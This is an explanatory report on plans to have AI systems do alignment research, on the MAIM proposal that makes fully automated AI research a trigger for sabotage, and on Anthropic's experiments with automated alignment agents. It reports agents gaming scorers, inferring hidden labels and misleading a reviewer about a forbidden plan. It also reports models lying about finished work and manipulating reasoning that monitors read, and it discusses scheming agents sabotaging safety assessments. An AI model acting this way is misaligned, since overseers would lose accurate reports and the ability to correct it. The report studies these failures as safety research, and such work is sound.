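# Automated alignment research and the proposed red line on AI systems that build AI

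## The red line on automated AI research and the threat of sabotage

The companies that build the most capable AI systems plan to have those systems do much of the research on keeping later systems under human control. A 2025 deterrence proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), treats fully automated AI research as a reason for rival states to sabotage the project doing it. If the safety research counts as fully automated AI research, the companies' plan would also give rival states a reason for sabotage under MAIM.

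### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers called weights that together turn an input (a question, a page of code) into an output. Developers set the weights through two stages of training rather than by hand.

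In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text and code through the network, which predicts each next fragment of a word from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This continues for trillions of fragments and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network has learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict what comes next. But it is not yet an assistant. It may well follow a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

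Post-training makes the raw model usable. People, or other models, write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the network to imitate them. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more frequent. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would say, or from an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Developers do most of their alignment work during post-training, when the model learns to follow instructions, refuse to help with weapons, and admit what it does not know. They also use post-training to make models much better at mathematics and programming, so it is not only a safety stage.

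The finished model is a file, so whoever holds it can run as many copies as their compute (chips and chip time) allows. The chips that trained the model can also run it. A human expert takes decades to educate and can't be copied, but once an AI system can do an expert's job, the supply of experts depends mostly on the supply of chips. Much of the argument below depends on this.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to check that they do. Much of the work is checking. A researcher may deliberately train a model to have a hidden bad goal and see whether colleagues can find it, search a network's internal activity for signs of deception, or build a monitor that watches what another model does. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply, through better network designs, better data and faster software for the chips.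 The two differ in purpose, but one technique can serve both. For example, training on human ratings made models better behaved and more useful. In automated alignment research, AI systems propose, run and interpret the alignment work while people set the goals or review the results.

### Intelligence recursion

The red line comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang released in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper discusses what states should do about superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The route to it that worries them most is automated AI research.

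They call that route an intelligence recursion and define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". An engineer who has an AI system suggest her next experiment and write her code, even all of it, is doing AI-assisted research. In a recursion, AI systems design the next generation of AI systems, which designs the one after that, without waiting for people. The definition names the two ends of a range but sets no threshold for how much human direction a project must lose before it counts as a recursion.

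To show why this would matter, Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million researchers around the clock. The authors assume that this would speed up AI development only tenfold, rather than a millionfold, but that would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

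There is good reason to expect a large drop, although the specific drop from a million to ten looks arbitrary. Researchers have to wait for experiments, which need chips, and adding researchers does not add chips. If a tenth of a project's duration goes on experiments that cannot be shortened, even infinitely fast researchers would finish only ten times faster. If experiments take up half the project, they would finish only twice as fast. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how far AI researchers can reduce their need for experiments, which the illustration does not specify.

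A factor of ten would be quite enough to alarm a rival. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025, and took the small gap as a reason to doubt that either country could pull decisively ahead. But let the leader start a tenfold recursion with a six-month lead. By the time the follower reaches the same starting point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. (This assumes that the speedup holds for the whole half-year and that the follower fails to steal the leader's weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.)

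The strategy paper gives two grounds for treating such a project as an emergency. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In a recursion, each generation of AI systems builds the next at a speed that leaves little time for review, so a flaw in an early system's goals could pass to its successors before anyone noticed it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that even the allies of a state attempting this would have cause for grave concern, because an AI system that escaped its makers would threaten those allies too.

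The other ground is strategic monopoly, meaning one state's complete dominance over its rivals. In this scenario, the recursion goes well for the state that owns it. A state that alone had superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might in the end undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance with effective missile defences. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure its rivals. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

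How much of this a nuclear power has to fear is debatable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney points out that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal by more exotic means would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for launch. But a government's belief that it faces domination matters as much for deterrence as whether that belief is true.

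### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a rival's recursion is dangerous whether it fails or succeeds, other states have a motive to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this to lead to a regime they call MAIM, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance faces preventive sabotage by its rivals. They call such sabotage a maiming attack.

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other would have retaliated. Under MAIM, a state instead acts first, against a project it regards as an imminent threat, and the racing state is deterred because it expects its project to break down. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They also note that it can work even if nobody knows who was responsible, because a developer whose training runs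 keep failing has a reason to reconsider.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, in which intelligence services find out what a rival's project is doing and where it is weak. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a training run, so that the model turns out worse than it should and its makers may not know why. Overt cyberattacks on a data centre, or on its power and cooling, are more severe, and the victim would know that somebody was interfering. If these milder measures fail, the next step is physical strikes on data centres, followed by wider conflict, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list extends to nuclear weapons, with the likelihood of use falling greatly from the mildest step to the most severe.

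The lower steps are cheaper and easier to deny. A small act of sabotage also warns a state that it has come close to something its rival will not tolerate, so it can still back off before anyone fires a missile.

All this assumes that AI projects are easy to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they are. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most of the companies is lax, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and fixing any of these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on competing.

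*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends preserving this vulnerability. It advises states not to harden their AI projects so much that rivals could see it as a drastic escalation. States should also spell out the escalation ladder in advance, keep discussing where the lines lie, and eventually move to mutual transparency and verification, possibly including AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Delaney extends this reasoning, arguing that anyone who prefers a MAIM regime to an American race for superintelligence should also want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. They should not want the highest grade of cybersecurity, because a rival that can get in by cyberattack has less need of missiles.

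The strategy's own plans for safeguards rely on automated research, and it leaves room for a recursion under human supervision, so the red line is not aimed at automation itself.

### The critics and the reply

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the regime would hold, because AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch and a state can therefore advance in steps too small to justify an attack. They add that the threat may not be credible, since a cyberattack on American data centres risks a nuclear response. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, object in their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state has little reason to stop its programme if stopping leaves it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage. Two of them propose other routes to stability in separate work. Mazarr, in *Promoting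 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can see each other's progress.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered the charge that MAIM has no red line. They said the red line is recursion. If a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". This goes further than the original paper's account of what states are likely to do, because it is a judgement about what would justify an attack.

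David Abecassis, one of the critics, argued that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years. If those projections are wrong and recursion comes too close to superintelligence to serve as a tripwire, they would have states use the same inspections and threats to enforce an earlier line with a wider margin. A safe zone just short of full autonomy might therefore not last, because the line could move to cover it.

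MAIM's proponents reply to the RAND objection that the strategy can be useful even against a state that will not be deterred. They argue that threats tied to especially risky methods push such a state towards less risky ones, that protecting a project against attack diverts resources from research, and that a state that continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. These arguments are fairly reasonable, but they change the goal from preventing a race to slowing one and making states' intentions clearer.

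Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of ambiguity is the part of their argument most relevant to automated alignment research. They argue that deterrence does not require a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The law also relies on imprecise words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that ambiguity has limits, since a threat to attack when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed test) arrives would be too vague to influence anyone's conduct. Within those limits, they would start with a vague line and clarify it through continuing talks between governments. If talks failed, the other side would learn from the early acts of sabotage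 that it had gone too far.

The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because a rival may be unsure whether a recursion has happened at all. When a cyberattack blacks out a city, everyone knows that something has happened, and the only uncertainty is whether it was bad enough to bring the response. Delaney calls even the line on recursion "quite fuzzy and continuous", though he also gives its defenders a better analogy. No one has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, and Russia is still more careful than it would be if incursions went unpunished. Specialists outside the deterrence debate have not settled how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement either. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson for the Institute for Security and Technology, takes up this question.

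An ambiguous red line may well restrain a reckless developer, but it works less well for a cautious one that wants to comply and has no way to find out where the line is. A company that hands its alignment research over to AI systems one step at a time is in that position.

### Whether any government has adopted the line

MAIM is both a proposal by private authors and a description of the incentives they think states already have. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurs the two. Delaney has since separated the descriptive claim that states will behave this way from the normative claim that people should try to bring such a regime about. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both claims, but say expressly that they are not advocating attacks.

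Delaney estimates the probability that the descriptive claim is true, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three, on the assumption that they are largely independent, gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but he takes the idea seriously and still thinks events will probably go otherwise.

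No government has publicly adopted MAIM or declared automated AI research a red line. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to much milder measures. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work towards military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official wording from both capitals, which also sets up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits but doesn't mention sabotage or AI systems that build AI.

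The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers the use of force, so a laboratory could automate all of its research without breaking it. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither government has said what they would be, and in the same week Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

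Governments may be preparing for sabotage even without a declared policy. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that spying on rival AI projects and readying attacks on data centres are normal duties of intelligence services and cyber commands, whatever their governments say in public. The underlying fear has also appeared in China's official press. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of the Chinese debate posted on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the article does not call for slowing down and that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

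## Developers' plans to automate alignment research, and the results so far

Developers want AI systems to do alignment research mainly because they have too few people to do it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Time spent on well-defined problems also leaves researchers less time for the vaguer, riskier questions that most need human judgement. AI systems already ease a similar shortage in capability research. If this continues while alignment research still depends on human experts, developers will build new systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, calls this a recipe for disaster, unless the alignment problem turns out to need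 little work or developers hold back capabilities while humans do the slow work of alignment.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a further reason in *An Alien Mind*. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, hiring more people would help but might not be enough.

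### The targets

The idea goes back at least to *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), in which OpenAI said its goal was to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. OpenAI reasoned that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it. Much of the later dispute is about whether checking really is much easier.

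In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. The team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate work that is hard to judge, and to search trained models automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. It would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its methods caught them. Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he co-authored Wen and colleagues' report.

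OpenAI now has the broader goal of building an automated AI researcher that would work on alignment among other subjects. The Information reported that in autumn 2025 Pachocki predicted systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is still substantial, since over half of the agents' recent successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People also set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

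Descriptions of the 2028 goal vary. Fortune (2026) describes a system that would decide for itself what to investigate and run the experiments, with people less involved than they are now. Earlier, in June 2026, OpenAI had described a more modest goal. It expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of its research in tandem with its own researchers. A laboratory could meet the more modest goal while people still chose every research question.

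In either version, the same system is supposed to do both AI research and alignment research. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and Pachocki treats building it, working with it on alignment and keeping people in the loop as a single priority. He adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but has chosen not to focus on that, because automating AI and alignment research is more urgent.

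Anthropic has a similar aim but gives no date. In its August 2026 account of an experiment, it wrote that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers. Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), reports that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code, run routine training and tests mostly by itself, and do most of the reading of transcripts to look for misbehaviour. In an informal poll late in 2025, managers of alignment teams were willing to give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools.

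### How each generation would help align the next

Developers do not expect the first automated researcher to align a superintelligence in one step. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual scheme, adapted from proposals by Carlsmith, Leike and others. The researchers, who work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, set out the scheme in order to criticise it.

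Their sketch treats AI development as a series of agents, numbered from 0, each more capable than the one before. Developers first build Agent 0, which can do practical alignment work such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that it is not scheming, by which Bowkis and colleagues mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, and copies of it help people align and assess Agent 2. The process repeats for each later agent.

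The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If assessors give each of a hundred agents a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 should be safe. The assessors also have to judge whether people will be able to check Agent N+1's research, because the next assessment will depend on that research.

People delegate more as the series goes on. Early on, they set the targets and broad directions and assemble the safety assessment themselves. Later, agents invent new metrics and lines of research and increasingly write the assessments, while people allocate resources and evaluate the results, much as a funding body evaluates grant-funded work. Developers hope that each agent will be only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can align it.

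A long chain of assessments is reliable only if each assessment is very reliable. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. Real mistakes would not be independent, because a scheming agent that goes undetected takes part in assessing its own successor.

### April 2026: training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic has tested parts of this scheme twice. The first experiment, in April 2026, addressed a central problem, how a supervisor can train a system more capable than itself. Researchers can't yet study this with superhuman systems, so they use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. The small model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the larger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the larger model learns the intended task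 despite the mistakes and ends up performing it better than the small model.

Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 75% after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered three quarters of the gap, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher.

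The models were small and openly available. The teacher had about half a billion weights and the student had about four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The agents chose their own methods, wrote the code, ran the training and sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

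One of the agents' simpler methods, which scored 0.75, looks at how the strong model already groups the training examples internally, then trains only on the half whose weak labels best fit that grouping. Wen and colleagues found this idea rather alien but could follow it. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in a little over 100 hours, compared with the agents' 800, and the human pair were tuning existing methods. The agents could also submit answers without limit, so they had many chances to fit their methods to the test. The methods' results outside that test are therefore better evidence of their worth.

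The results were mixed. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, about double the human baseline on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that they did not get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

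The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but the agents found new tricks after the environment was patched. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also passed a second test, on questions chosen to differ from the training data, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues conclude that future work should test such methods on entirely new datasets, and that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and trying ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

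People shaped the result by choosing the problem, the models, the data and the measure of success, and by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as looking at the model's internal workings. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached nearly three times the human baseline. A detailed workflow, by contrast, made them perform worse. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes proposing directions as the only meaningful role that people played in the research. That seems to understate their role, since the agents' scores were meaningful only after someone had built a sound test and excluded results obtained by cheating.

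### August 2026: repairing ten kinds of misbehaviour

The second experiment was closer to the everyday work of an alignment team. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce known kinds of misbehaviour. They picked ten, including deception, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), compliance with disguised harmful requests, and power seeking. For each, they chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve and three to five public benchmarks that measure the behaviour.

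Four agents first surveyed the published literature on the problem. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result, so it couldn't rewrite its reasoning afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent had about half an hour on one chip to train the target model, and a separate program scored the outcome.

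A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent had to improve on all of them. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

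Anthropic reports that the agents improved the models on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every problem, the best method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For almost all the problems, they also carried over to Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model grades the responses. In longer runs on two models with 32 and 72 billion weights, agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour together. This is considerably better evidence of transfer than the April experiment produced. One reason may be the variety of benchmarks, since an agent that optimised for only one found methods that did not carry over.

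Yueh-Han and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted any. Yueh-Han and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest, because people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The headline result on deception also needs care because it compares averages. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, against 20% for the average of six human proposals, but their best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Cost may matter more than quality here, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and the safety researchers received $150.

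Human directions no longer helped. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own. This weakens the suggestion from April that people are needed to point the agents in different directions. The agents may still depend on human ideas, though, because each of these runs began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on one published technique, and when the researchers removed the literature survey in a single test run, the agents closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%.

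The evidence that the repairs left the models' abilities intact is weaker than Anthropic suggests in its summary. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed, but drops on all ten are hard to attribute to chance. Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge that at their sample sizes the check would catch only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

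The last part of the experiment came closest to having Agent N align Agent N+1. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

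That is an impressive result for so little data, but it only partly supports the scheme. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced its final score, and the models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The scheme does call for small steps, but it calls for many of them. It also requires an estimate of whether the new model is scheming, which a score for visible behaviour doesn't provide.

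The monitors found less cheating this time, confirming it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may differ. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can already rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it.

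People again decided what counted as success. They chose the ten problems, wrote the rules and vetted each benchmark by reading about 25 test questions and 25 model answers. Yueh-Han and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment leaves much untested. Rare or new kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmark, so agents would have nothing to optimise. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, which makes each trial slow. Alignment could then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, a standard part of building a frontier model.

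### Errors that reviewers miss

Both experiments involved what alignment researchers call crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success that experts agree on, such as proving a theorem or writing working code. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well. Yueh-Han and colleagues chose their problems partly so that they could use a benchmark to check whether a repair worked, instead of relying on fallible human judgment.

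Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about the fuzzy tasks in alignment research on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they argue that a safety assessment depends on at least two of these. They think the crisp tasks are not a concern, and some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define exactly what makes something a bus.

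Researchers can't safely test a powerful system by releasing it where it could do serious harm. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of internal activity, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system. Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that this lack of safe feedback could make alignment research harder to automate than capability research, where a developer can train a model, measure it and try again.

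The other task is combining the evidence. If ten studies each indicate that a new agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million, provided their errors are independent. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. An assessor who missed the shared assumption would be far too confident, even if every study reported its own uncertainty accurately. Copies of one model seem especially likely to produce studies with hidden shared assumptions, because they have the same weights and training.

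Human researchers also make mistakes of both kinds. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that an ether carried light waves, and experiments eventually showed that they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an overconfident assessment in time, because they might discover the error only after a dangerous system has been released.

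They also expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find than people's. When developers train a system on human approval, the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to overlook. Reviewers may not think to look for others. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce far more work than people can read carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that nobody can follow. Today's systems already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

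Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that honest agents and diligent reviewers could produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside the cases where a scheming Agent 0 sabotages the research, or where the research fails and everybody knows it.

Reviewers who know that AI-generated research is unreliable can partly address this by giving it less weight. The main harm would then be slower progress rather than false confidence. A thousand papers from agents might count for no more than a few from trusted colleagues. But a developer that automated research to gain speed, and is under pressure to release its next model, would have a strong incentive to give the agents' papers more weight than that.

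Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for the fuzzy work, both of which have unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check, such as predicting the outcome of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing a good new test. But to confirm that it had, they would have to judge the new test, which they couldn't do to begin with. Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until they reach a point that a person can settle. Existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

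### The case for going ahead

Leike and Carlsmith both acknowledged the difficulty before Bowkis and colleagues published. Leike accepts that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and reports that his colleagues made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He is still optimistic because he thinks researchers can avoid much of the problem.

One approach is to turn fuzzy questions into measurable ones. PGR does this for weak supervision, and automated audits like Petri do it for the behaviour of finished models. As evidence that such measures are useful, Leike cites Anthropic's models, which scored much better on these audits by the end of 2025 than in May of that year, after quite simple changes to their training. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing detailed criteria and revising them until agents can no longer easily exploit them. If agents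 are bad at choosing research questions, they can try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and replicate them several times.

He also thinks the task is easier than it looks, because people only have to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Since the system would work at a human level in their own field, they could read and understand its work. The system could also work out how to align a superintelligence if people could eventually have done so.

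Leike's proposals address weak research better than they address errors shared across experiments. Repeating an experiment guards against chance results, but if the same model designs, runs and interprets each repetition, a mistaken assumption can survive all of them. He observes that judgements of taste currently take up only a small part of researchers' time. This is a good reason to expect automation to speed up research greatly, but time spent is a poor measure of risk, because deciding that there is enough evidence to release a model may take only an afternoon. The claim that people will be able to read the system's work is better supported for now by Wen and colleagues' experience, though they too expect that agents optimising only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

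Carlsmith suggests an order for the work and sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge the first kind, which includes much capability research, by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions, and people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and disagreements last. He classes most experimental alignment work as normal science, and overall strategies and safety cases as conceptual research. His examples of conceptual research include a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues on Google DeepMind's general approach to AGI safety.

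Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using a huge amount of it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. Automated researchers could test which forms of debate help people reach correct answers, or study how models behave when they move from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. They could also make much faster progress on reading a network's internal activity, which would let people judge research partly by the process that produced it, as they do with a colleague whose honesty they have reason to trust. Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies need to solve the same evaluation problems before they can automate business strategy or cancer research.

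Developers could automate alignment research without giving up all oversight. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI system that does alignment research at the level of top human experts from what he calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. Agents could work without pause while people review the results and step in only when they find a problem. It would be hard to say where such a project falls between assisted research and the fully autonomous research that the deterrence proposal treats as a red line.

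Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute that combining experimental results into an estimate of risk is partly conceptual work, and that people are not reliably good at it. They differ over the first trustworthy automated researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can assess that system largely with today's methods, without major conceptual advances, and that it can then help with the harder assessments. Bowkis and colleagues think that serious errors could enter the assessments even with people reviewing the work, and that each later generation of systems would inherit them.

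The experiments do not settle this, because in both of them the researchers already had a way to measure whether an answer was right. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that might settle it. Researchers could give agents the records of a finished study too recent to be in their training data and see whether they reach the correct conclusion. Or one team could hide errors in a set of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help.

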